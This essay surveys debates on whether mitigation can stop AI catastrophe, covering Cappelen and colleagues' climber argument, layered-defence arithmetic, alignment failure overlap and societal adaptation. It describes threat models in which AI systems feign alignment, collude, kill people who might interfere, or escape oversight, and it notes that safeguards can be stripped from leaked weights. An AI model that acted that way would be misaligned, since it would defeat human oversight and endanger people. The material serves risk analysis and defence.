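# Ordinary Mitigation and Existential-Risk Mitigation for AI: When Defensive Measures Help and When They Are Insufficient

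## Ordinary mitigation, prevention and final catastrophe

In research on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), mitigation means reducing the damage after a failure, and prevention means making the failure less likely. Hardly anyone objects to mitigation itself, but researchers disagree about how much it can achieve when a failure threatens all of humanity, and about whether it can leave people worse off by making further AI development look safer than it is.

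In their 2024 philosophy paper *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that, under certain assumptions, safety measures for AI are dangerous because they postpone the first serious failure until the systems are more powerful. They nonetheless write that they have "no quarrel with ordinary mitigation efforts". In their example, we know that an AI system will infect a woman called Alice with a potentially lethal virus tomorrow. An effective antiviral would help her, and somebody ought to develop one. They grant that their argument is no reason to withhold the drug from her.

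They add the condition that the measures must not encourage faster development of more powerful AI systems. They also think mitigation will do little to reassure anyone worried about what they call a "final AI Armageddon".

The concession is smaller than it looks, because Alice's infection is far less severe than the AI failures Cappelen and colleagues have in mind. They propose defining an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they add that other definitions would also serve. Most of what governments and developers would like to know concerns cases between an infection like Alice's and an existential catastrophe, where a measure might save thousands or millions of people and might also affect what developers build next.

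### Mitigation, prevention, misuse and misalignment

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the difference between mitigation and prevention with a rock climber who is bound to fall. A safety net or padding at the foot of the cliff is mitigation, since it softens a fall that happens anyway. A measure that stops her from falling is prevention. Handles fixed to the rock do both, because they make a fall less likely and give her something to grab on the way down.

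The same overlap exists in AI. The paper lists containment (running a system in an environment it cannot easily leave) and safe interruptibility (designing a system so its operators can halt it) among its mitigation strategies because both limit the harm of a failure. A safeguard, which is a developer's restriction on a model or on access to it, is more often a form of prevention. For example, a model's refusal to help design a pathogen makes an outbreak less likely, whereas an antiviral helps people who fall ill without changing the chance of an outbreak.

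AI failures can start with misuse, which is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI system, or with misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early example of misalignment in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), in which a superintelligent machine receives a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He listed misuse separately, including a tyrant or terrorist who builds a doomsday virus. In Alice's case, the drug works the same whether a person ordered the infection or the system chose it. What happens afterward may differ greatly, because a misaligned system is still running and still has its goal.

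From here on, "ordinary mitigation" means mitigation, such as an antiviral, a software patch or a backup, of a limited harm from which society can recover. "Existential-risk mitigation" means mitigation meant to stop an AI failure that has already begun from becoming a final catastrophe. Many writers use "mitigating existential risk" more broadly, for anything that lowers the risk, including prevention. The phrase has this broad sense in the abstract of *AI safety* (2025), the version of the Cappelen paper in *Philosophical Studies*. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would then count as mitigation, although a ban softens no damage and works, if it works, by stopping the failure from starting. The narrower sense is better because it separates mitigation from prevention, the difference that matters for Alice.

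Some researchers would rather not sort measures in this way. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for approaching all efforts to prevent or mitigate harms from AI on their merits, without arbitrary distinctions, and objects that people have treated work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. That is a fair complaint about ranking, but the distinction between ordinary and existential-risk mitigation need not rank anything. It reflects a difference in what people can learn from failure. Doctors can test an antiviral on patients, count who recovers and improve the drug, but nobody would be left to learn from a measure that failed to prevent human extinction.

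### What makes a catastrophe final

Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal), which gives six categories. A risk is endurable if its victims can recover or cope, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them. Alice faces a personal risk that is terminal without the drug and might be endurable with it. Existential risks are those that are global and terminal, where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

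Bostrom classed a conventional world war and a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that he sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so moves historical violence on a planetary scale into a lesser class. Bostrom had partly anticipated the objection, writing that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor, and that such events could be terminal for persecuted groups. His categories are useful for judging whether anyone can repair the damage, but they are a poor guide to how much the victims suffer.

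Later definitions also emphasize permanence. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He names three ways of losing it: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia. Even a new dark age would fall outside his definition if it ended. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives similar reasons for not defining the term by extinction alone. Survivors of a war or pandemic might remain at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilization, or a totalitarian regime might use new technology to control the whole world permanently. "Final catastrophe" means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, after which nothing can be repaired or learned.

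Greaves also points out that, shortly after a global takeover, an observer might think it very likely to last forever but could not know. If existential catastrophes are defined by actual outcomes, a takeover whose regime fell after thirty years would never have been one. Extinction leaves nobody to resist or rebuild, but survivors of other existential catastrophes may be unable to tell whether their efforts can still make a difference. Philosophers also disagree about how bad early extinction would be. Greaves notes that the answer depends on whether the lives of people who would otherwise have existed add to the good, and on how much weight suffering has against happiness. She thinks even those who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad are likely to regard a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe on that scale.

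Permanence matters because people have learned to handle other dangers by trial and error. Bostrom's examples include Chernobyl, Bhopal, earthquakes, the two world wars, influenza and smallpox. Disasters of these types have happened many times, and societies responded by seeing what happened, limiting the damage and improving their habits and institutions. Bostrom calls this reactive approach "unworkable" for existential risks because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. Ord likewise says that such risks require foresight and that humanity must avoid falling victim even once.

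Ordinary mitigation can start out mediocre and improve with experience. If the first version of an antiviral saves only half the patients, that is still a large benefit, and doctors learn something that helps them make the second version. A measure against a final catastrophe has to work the first time it is needed, because a failure would leave no one to study it.

Bostrom acknowledges limits to his point. Some threats have milder relatives to learn from, as small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of large ones, although he adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. He also recommends researching antiviral drugs and developing and stockpiling antidotes to reduce the existential risk from pandemics. He argues that the measures that contain a limited epidemic would also help against an unlimited one. This fits with what he says about trial and error,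 provided that the learning comes from smaller outbreaks and the stockpile is ready beforehand. The same measures can therefore serve as both ordinary and existential-risk mitigation, though the harm they have to stop differs.

A countermeasure may also be too weak to prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to design a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. A vaccine that halves deaths is well worth having, but a population relying on it would still be in terrible trouble.

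### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a simple way to estimate how much a measure that takes effect after a disaster begins can reduce the chance of extinction. It distinguishes three layers of defence. Prevention reduces the likelihood that a catastrophe begins. Response reduces the likelihood that it grows to global scale. Resilience reduces the likelihood that a global catastrophe kills everyone or makes long-term recovery impossible; people on submarines, isolated communities and stores of food all contribute to it. Most of what others call mitigation falls under response, including work done in advance to limit the damage.

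To cause extinction, a risk has to get through all three layers. Let *c* be the probability that it causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has begun, and *e* the probability that everyone dies, given that it has become global. The probability of extinction *p* is the product:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

If, for illustration, *c* is 20%, *g* is 10% and *e* is 5%, the probability of extinction is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any one of the factors halves this probability.

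| Change | *c* | *g* | *e* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| Better prevention | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Better response | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Better resilience | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.0005 |

In this example, cutting *c* by five percentage points lowers the total by a quarter, while the same cut to *g* halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times. Since the easy gains in any one layer run out, a large enough budget should usually be spread across all three. By this analysis, mitigation matters as much as prevention, which gives it a much larger role than Cappelen and colleagues do.

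The scheme covers only extinction, so Alice's infection alone is too small for it. If her virus spreads, the antiviral's place in the scheme depends on what the drug does. If early treatment keeps patients from infecting others, the drug belongs to response and lowers *g*. If it arrives when the pandemic is already worldwide and makes the disease survivable, it belongs to resilience, where Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put treatments that make a disease non-fatal. In either role, the drug doesn't directly change *c*, the chance that somebody releases a virus.

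Such measures are fairly well suited to an engineered pandemic, which grows through many steps of infection. Each step is a chance to intervene, and earlier intervention is better. The paper also classifies a different kind of risk, in which an AI agent improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people so that they cannot interfere with its objectives. The damage may then grow in one or a few large jumps, with few chances to respond. An agent trying to kill everyone can also anticipate the survivors' plans. An antiviral would block one of its methods, but the agent could try another.

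In the formula, that means values of *g* and *e* close to 100%, and the paper warns that it may be much harder to bring such a probability down to 50% than to halve a small one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that *c* is 1% and both *g* and *e* are 90%. The probability of extinction is then 0.81%. A response measure that lowers *g* to 80% reduces it by one ninth, to 0.72%, while halving *c* would reduce it to about 0.41%. Whether a highly capable AI would push *g* and *e* that high is an open question that the formula cannot answer.

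The scheme also leaves out interactions between the layers, as its inventors acknowledge. They give the example of a traffic restriction that slows a pandemic but also slows research into a treatment. For AI, the interaction to worry about is that mitigation could weaken prevention. If a measure halves *g* but leads developers to take risks that double *c*, the changes cancel and *p* stays the same. If *c* more than doubles, everyone is in greater danger than before, even though the measure itself is effective. Systems that arrive earlier and are also more powerful could raise *g* and *e* too.

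Evaluating any mitigation measure therefore requires evidence about whether society can recover from the harm the measure is meant to limit, and whether the measure changes how fast or how far developers push AI.

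## The argument that mitigation cannot stop a final catastrophe

Cappelen and colleagues first give a short argument against AI safety measures in general. They then consider mitigation as a way out of that argument, and give three reasons why it would do little against the worst cases. Someone who rejects the general argument still has to address these reasons, because they would limit what mitigation can achieve even if safety measures never made anything worse.

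### A climber who is certain to fall

Cappelen and colleagues imagine a rock climber who has started a climb that we are sure she cannot finish. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her grip. The chalk will get her higher, but it won't stop her from falling. A fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from near the top would kill her. They conclude that it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk.

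In the AI version, the safety measure is the chalk, the power of the system is the height, and a failure is the fall. The argument has four premises:

1. **Certain Failure:** We are sure that a safety failure will occur.
2. **Getting Worse:** The more power we expect AI to have when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** We expect AI to have more power at its first failure if we provide safety than if we don't.
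4. **Common Decency:** We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

Comparison links the safety measure to a more powerful system at the first failure, and Getting Worse links the more powerful system to a worse world. Common Decency then rules out the measure. The premises mostly concern expectations, because a short fall onto spikes can be worse for the climber than a long fall onto pillows. The argument requires only that long falls are worse on average. Only the first premise still requires certainty.

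As before, a failure is an event that kills at least 10,000 people. Cappelen and colleagues exempt many everyday precautions from the argument, such as sterilizing surgical instruments and using checklists in aircraft maintenance. A sterile scalpel does not become more dangerous over time, so the second and third premises don't apply to it. The argument also doesn't cover a pause in AI development, since a pause would keep systems from gaining power before they fail. In the abstract of the journal version, Cappelen and colleagues limit their claim to "certain AI safety measures".

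### Three replies and the premises they deny

Optimists deny Certain Failure. They think safety can improve faster than danger grows, so the failure may never come. Cappelen and colleagues point out that making disasters rarer is not enough to support this reply, because AI systems will become more powerful during the longer wait for the next disaster.

Mitigators accept that a failure is coming but deny Getting Worse. A fall from forty feet into a good net might do less harm than a fall from ten feet without one.

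Holists object to judging a measure by the first failure alone. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first deadly attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000. We should obviously save it anyway, because 2,000 more people live.

Cappelen and colleagues classify Holism as a denial of Comparison, but this example doesn't fit that description. Saving the village does make the first attack bigger, as Comparison predicts. The faulty step is Getting Worse, which goes from a bigger first attack to a worse world. Holists and mitigators therefore reject the same premise for different reasons.

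Other holists say that a serious failure would teach us how to avoid later ones, or that the benefits of AI outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every later climb too. They respond to the argument about benefits by noting that a system able to cure cancer could also create a horrific virus, and they call it dangerous to gamble that the good effects will outweigh the bad.

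### Why the argument doesn't count against the antiviral

Alice's antiviral resembles the sterile scalpel. It doesn't make any AI system more powerful, so Comparison gives no reason to withhold it. It also makes the infection less harmful, however powerful the system that caused it was. A single infection is far below the threshold for a failure, so curing Alice does not postpone a failure.

Suppose an AI system helps start an outbreak that would kill 20,000 people, and a drug reduces the toll to 2,000. By the 10,000-death definition, no failure has happened, so the first failure is still to come, possibly from a more powerful system. Read literally, the premises would then count against a drug that saved 18,000 lives.

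That is hard to accept, and it supports the holists' complaint about looking only at the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues warn that the choice of definition is "delicate". Their concession is better read as saying that a drug is worth having at any scale unless it speeds up AI development.

### Bottlenecking

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that mitigation would still fail against a final catastrophe: bottlenecking, the perfection barrier and equilibrium fluctuation. They first use these against Optimism and then apply them to mitigation. They acknowledge that all three may rest on empirical assumptions that need further investigation, so it is worth separating what is true by definition from what would have to be measured.

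Bottlenecking is the claim that every protective measure depends on fallible people, rules or devices, which limits its reliability. Mitigation often relies on human oversight, regulation and physical fail-safes. An emergency shutdown, for example, needs an operator who notices the danger in time and a switch that works. Cappelen and colleagues infer that mitigation has a fundamental limit on how well it can work, while the damage AI could do keeps growing.

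The claim that such measures can fail is close to a conceptual truth. How often they fail is an empirical question, and the paper gives no figures. A limit of 90% reliability and a limit of 99.9999% would both count as bottlenecks, but a government would plan very differently for them. We also can't infer from a limit on each measure how reliable several measures can be together.

### When several layers fail together

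Suppose there are three layers of protection and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10). If one shared cause accounts for every failure, all three fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third layers add no protection.

Even slight dependence between layers can make them much more likely to fail together. Suppose each of the three layers still fails 10% of the time, but in 2% of cases a common cause disables them all, and in the remaining cases they fail independently. All three then fail together about 2.1% of the time, roughly twenty times the 0.1% rate for fully independent layers.

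*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to methods for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Ten methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. To see which is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai took seven methods and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged which methods each condition threatens.

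| Condition | Methods it threatens (of 7) | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the extra cost of safety | 2 | 1 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Models learn early to pretend that they are aligned | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, produces broad misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
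| Models extend their safety training to new situations in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |

The cheapest methods have the most failure conditions in common. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers, on ratings by another AI system, or on supervision from someone less capable than the model. The same five conditions could make all three methods fail, so combining them adds much less protection than it seems to.

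Dung and Mai see more promise in combining methods with different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai's table, the two methods share only one weakness, the risk that models generalize badly from their training. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

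Dung and Mai reached these judgments by reasoning, without experiments, and call them exploratory and highly uncertain. Their text and table also disagree in places. For example, in one method, people break a hard task into pieces for weaker AI systems. The table lists this method as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be vulnerable to both. The table is better evidence that failures can overlap than of how much they overlap.

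The study also covers prevention. Dung and Mai set aside monitoring and other controls that limit harm from imperfectly aligned systems, but consider them promising additions because they differ so much from the methods in the table. That difference is a good reason to want mitigation. A model that fools its trainers has defeated several kinds of training at once, but that alone doesn't stop a factory from making antivirals. However, a capable system with a plan could attack the factory too, causing both prevention and mitigation to fail.

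Defences can also depend on one another in ways that stay hidden until a crisis. Kate Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, compares some AI risks to a financial crisis. Banks short of cash could borrow from other banks, so for a long time one bank's troubles did not bring the system down, even as reserves fell everywhere. Past a certain point, the same connections left the banks vulnerable together. She suggests that people need ways to test how resilient whole social systems are to AI, as central banks now stress-test banks. Testing an antiviral stockpile, a hospital network and a power grid separately would miss the case in which one attack on computer systems stops all three.

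#### What a fallible layer is worth

*AI Survival Stories*, a later paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, estimates the probability of survival by multiplying layers in this way. It describes four ways humanity could survive: science never produces extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, its goals give it no reason to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable systems whose goals do give them a reason. The last, which the paper calls oversight, is the closest to existential-risk mitigation, although much of it would work by catching a system before it does any harm.

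The calculation doesn't require the layers to be independent, because each layer's probability of failure is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. If that probability is 50% at each of the four layers, the probability that humanity is destroyed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If it is 90% at each layer, the result is about 66%, and if it is 10%, the result is 0.01%. Because the results vary so widely, the calculation is more useful for comparing measures than for predicting the future.

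Used that way, it is fairly favorable to mitigation, because a measure can still be useful when bottlenecks make it insufficient. If the chance that oversight succeeds rises from 50% to 75% and nothing else changes, the 6.25% risk falls to about 3.1%. Oversight that fails a quarter of the time is still far too unreliable to make anyone feel safe, but the improvement halves the risk.

Critics disagree about which way these estimates err. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that if we have no reason to favour one outcome over another, the relations between the layers make doom more probable than it first appears. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, thinks the method may overestimate the danger because it leaves out some ways to survive, such as a world with many superhuman AI systems. In reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept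 that their figure is in principle an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They are willing to add a fifth layer, in which aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones. If that layer also had a 50% chance of working after the others had failed, it would halve the estimated probability of doom again.

### The perfection barrier

The perfection barrier is the claim that each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage needs no precision. Cappelen and colleagues compare improving safety to aiming at smaller and smaller parts of a dartboard, whereas someone who just wants to do damage can throw anywhere. If the bullseye covers a tenth of the board, hitting it can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the innermost tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again.

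According to this argument, the barrier is even greater for mitigation than for prevention, because mitigation starts after the harm has begun. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing in a rock, but cancelling the ripple would take extremely fine adjustments, and more of them as it spreads. Some damage, such as a death, is irreversible.

The point about death is true by definition, but mitigation only has to reduce the damage, and crude measures can do that. A harbour wall protects boats without cancelling each wave, and quarantine slows an epidemic even if nobody knows exactly who is infected. The ripple analogy fits the task of restoring a pond to its state before the rock hit, which is much harder than keeping people nearby dry.

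Whether safety gets harder at every step is an empirical question that depends on how people pursue it. If they keep improving a single device, they may well find each gain harder than the last. But if they add independent layers that each fail 10% of the time, every layer cuts the chance of total failure tenfold, and the tenth need not be harder to add than the first. The perfection barrier exists if new layers keep sharing the weaknesses of old ones, but not if independent layers are plentiful and easy to add. The overlap that Dung and Mai describe therefore supports the barrier better than the dartboard does.

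The dartboard analogy can even be reversed for human extinction, because the attacker is then the one who has to be nearly perfect. Killing many people takes little precision, but killing everyone means reaching even the remote survivors on whom Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' layer of resilience depends. Random destruction would probably miss some of them.

This helps less against a highly capable AI system that is searching for the survivors, because its damage wouldn't be random. It barely helps against a permanent takeover, because a regime can control humanity's future without finding every person. The perfection barrier is most convincing for these two kinds of catastrophe and least convincing for a pandemic that runs its course.

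### Equilibrium fluctuation and small risks that add up

Equilibrium fluctuation is the claim that even if people use AI to improve their defences as fast as AI raises the danger, so that the two stay balanced on average, danger will sometimes be ahead. Cappelen and colleagues imagine Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually have the advantage, but Luthor needs to get ahead only once to cause a disaster, and the later that happens, the worse it will be.

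According to this argument, a small lapse in mitigation does more harm as AI systems become more powerful, and over a long enough period some lapse will be too large to contain. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues describe a more concrete mechanism, in which people are exposed for a while when a new capability appears that existing safety methods don't yet cover. Enough of these periods could destroy humanity even if there were almost no danger between them.

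The arithmetic behind the argument is sound. If the risk of a final catastrophe is 0.1% a year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance of catastrophe. Reducing it to 10% over the same period would require keeping the annual risk near 0.01%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk.

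Vredenburgh describes how this total risk can build up without anyone choosing it. Each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system may add very little risk and bring real benefits. A regulator could reasonably approve each decision on its own but might stop the series if it considered them all together. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a problem in practice, and add that the total risk will at some point exceed what an ideally cautious regulator would accept, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

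But this assumes that the risk stays constant. If it instead starts at 1% a year, ten times higher than before, and halves every decade, the chance of catastrophe is about 10% in the first decade, and each later decade adds roughly half as much as the one before it. The total never exceeds about 18%, so humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving forever, even though some risk remains every year.

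More generally, there is a chance of surviving forever only if the sum of the annual risks over all future years is finite. In the last row of the table below, the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, but extremely slowly.

| Annual risk (all invented) | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | For ever |
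|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 93% | 0% |

People in the bottom row are better off for the first thousand years and long afterwards, though someone who cared only about the last column would prefer the middle row. Even if a catastrophe will happen given enough time, that fact may be a poor guide to what anyone should do this century.

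The falling-risk example shows that survival does not require perfection, but it gives no reason to believe that the risk will fall, let alone halve every ten years while AI systems become more capable. For that to happen, protection would have to improve faster than danger grows, and the perfection barrier is a reason to doubt that it will. Equilibrium fluctuation therefore combines a mathematical claim with a forecast. The mathematical claim is that disaster is certain in the long run if the yearly chance of a fatal lapse stays above some fixed positive level and the years are independent. The forecast is that the chance will stay above that level, which depends on future technology and institutions.

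The total risk also depends on whether the risks in different years are independent. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues say that small risks tend to accumulate if they are not perfectly correlated. But suppose a safety method has a 0.1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that will eventually be fatal, and otherwise works every year. The risk over 1,000 years is then no more than 0.1%, because only that one flaw could cause the disaster. Shared causes of failure weaken layered defenses, because the backup fails along with the layer it backs up, but across years they keep the risk from adding up. The real risk presumably lies between full independence and a single shared cause, because some flaws last and new systems bring new ones.

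### Whether Certain Failure assumes the conclusion

Accumulation also bears on the obvious objection that Certain Failure, the general argument's first premise, assumes the conclusion. Strictly speaking, it doesn't, because the conclusion that we shouldn't provide some safety measures doesn't follow from that premise alone. But a person who doubts that AI will fail has little reason to accept the rest of the argument, and small changes to the premise have large effects.

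Suppose a failure is certain with or without a safety measure, but the measure delays it and raises the death toll from 100,000 to 150,000. The measure then adds 50,000 deaths. If the measure instead gives a 50% chance that the failure never happens, the expected toll is 75,000, which is 25,000 lower than without the measure, even though any failure that does occur is worse. Similarly, the climber is better off without chalk if she is certain to fall, but chalk may be worth using if it gives her a decent chance of reaching the top.

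Over a few thousand years, some event with 10,000 deaths looks likely at almost any steady rate of risk, so Certain Failure is more plausible than it first sounds, but only for failures of that size. A disaster that kills 10,000 people is terrible, but society can recover from it. Concluding that a final catastrophe will follow also requires showing that the failure will grow until nothing can stop it.

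In their discussion of Holism, Cappelen and colleagues call it implausible to be completely certain of an AI Armageddon, because a superintelligent system might ignore us much as we ignore ants. Svarc (2025) argues in *Defending Alignment* that *AI Survival Stories* fails to show that extremely powerful AI systems will come into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never meant to prove this, and that their challenges are reasons to think alignment is less likely to succeed. If that is right, a measure that improves the odds of avoiding a final catastrophe has some value even if it can't guarantee survival.

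### Handles on the cliff

Cappelen and colleagues come closest to endorsing a safety measure for the climber when they discuss handles fixed to the rock. With handles, as with chalk, she may climb higher before she falls. But handles also slow a fall, so we can no longer judge from her height how badly she will be hurt, and it becomes harder to say whether Getting Worse is true. They write that climbing with handles "could be a great idea", since the expected injury may be smaller even though she falls from a greater height.

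They suggest adversarial training as one AI counterpart. Developers train a model on examples of attacks, which may remove weaknesses before anyone exploits them and reduce the damage when someone tries. In the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, a measure that halves both the chance that a catastrophe begins and the chance that it spreads would cut the probability of extinction by three quarters.

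That calculation again assumes that the two benefits are independent. If a handle comes out of the rock while the climber is hanging from it, she falls and has nothing to grab. Similarly, an attack that adversarial training did not anticipate may both get past the model and do its full damage. A climber who trusts the handles would still benefit from a net below her, if someone else has tied it to something other than the handles.

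## Whether society can defend itself against highly capable AI

Safeguards that do not depend on the AI system have to come from the society around it, including its hospitals, software companies and police forces. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of preparation "adaptation". It means changing society to reduce the expected harm from AI, taking as given what AI systems can do and how widely they have spread.

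### From a capability to a harm

The paper divides the path from a new capability to its damage into five steps: development, diffusion to users, a potentially harmful use, an initial harm and the wider impact. Most safeguards apply to the first two steps, where developers and regulators can limit what a model can do or who has access to it. Adaptation applies to the last three. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds.

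Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a new AI model to automatically write spear-phishing messages, which are deceptive and tailored to particular people.

| Step | What happens | Type of measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The criminal targets a company's staff | Avoidance | The company makes names and contact details harder to find |
| Initial harm | Someone falls for a message, and the criminal gets into an arms manufacturer's files | Defence | Staff get training and automatic warnings; few people can open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval |
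| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy | The company keeps false documents among the real ones; the government gives staff with practical know-how less reason to work for the foreign state |

Avoidance is a form of prevention, and remedy is a form of mitigation. Defence can be either, because training may prevent a break-in and strict access rules limit what an intruder can reach.

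Suppose criminals try this 1,000 times a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The annual loss is $100 million. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success would reduce the annual loss to $12.5 million. None of the three measures has to be close to perfect, because companies can recover from the losses that remain.

Bernardi and colleagues doubt that safeguards alone are enough, partly because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. By one estimate, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more developers build models with a given capability, some will release them without safeguards. Others may lose control of their model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone who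 has the weights can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Restrictions can also block legitimate uses, since a model that refuses virology questions to stop terrorists may also refuse them from medical students.

Adaptation requires society to keep repeating a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify and assess the risks.
2. Find possible responses and evaluate them.
3. Carry out the best ones and measure whether they work.

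The paper defines resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going. Bernardi's shorter account, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* (AI Resilience), gives road safety as a success. Deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. Seatbelts and airbags are changes to the car, so the example supports making technology safer as much as adapting to it. Society also learned slowly, and much of the evidence came from fatal crashes. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that this would be especially serious where a temporary lapse does permanent damage.

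They also illustrate the framework with loss of control, without claiming that the measures would work. In their example, nobody intends harm. Companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, and then need AI auditors because people can no longer follow the work. The initial harm is that AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. If the systems are misaligned, the result could be an existential catastrophe.

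For avoidance, regulators could keep AI out of sensitive roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new drugs. For defence, the law could require human involvement in some decisions, and auditors could check others before anyone acts on them. For remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles.

That remedy needs an agency with the power and the independent judgment to use it. This is plausible early in a gradual handover, when one company's system has gone wrong and officials can see that it has. It is much less plausible once the officials rely on similar systems for their evidence. Another suggested defence is research to make AI systems do what we want even when people can't supervise them. This is alignment research, which changes the systems themselves, so it seems to fall outside the paper's definition of adaptation.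 In the highest-stakes cases, the framework therefore depends partly on the approach it was meant to complement.

### How much time defenders have

Adaptation is easiest when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, but once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

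She compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch the large stockpiles, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that governments can't keep a dangerous capability from terrorists indefinitely and should concentrate on preparing before terrorists get it. They can gain time to prepare by slowing the capability's spread for a while or by forecasting it sooner. Her suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing antivirals that work against many viruses.

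The delay may be short. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026) put the gap between the best models and publicly available capabilities at "at most a few months". This is consistent with Toner's couple of years, because the public can use a model over the internet long before it runs on a laptop. A few months is enough time to patch a program but far too little to refit the ventilation in a country's hospitals, so slow measures like that have to begin before the capability exists, on the basis of a forecast.

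Narayanan and Kapoor think a short gap makes resilience more urgent. Restrictions on AI models depend on a single chokepoint, and one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat them. Resilience spreads the defences across many organizations, which also makes it politically difficult. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, while resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among agencies, hospitals and power companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think the US government is bad at this kind of work and should improve.

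The other side expects AI to advance too quickly for society to defend itself this way. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier work, predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and that the resulting systems will overcome the limits their argument relies on. Toner partly agrees, writing that she doesn't much like our chances if several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and the possibility of losing control of AI all arrive within a few years.

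She also says that her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. Defenders may get no buffer against a misaligned system, because it has a dangerous capability from the start, while a terrorist has to wait until the capability spreads.

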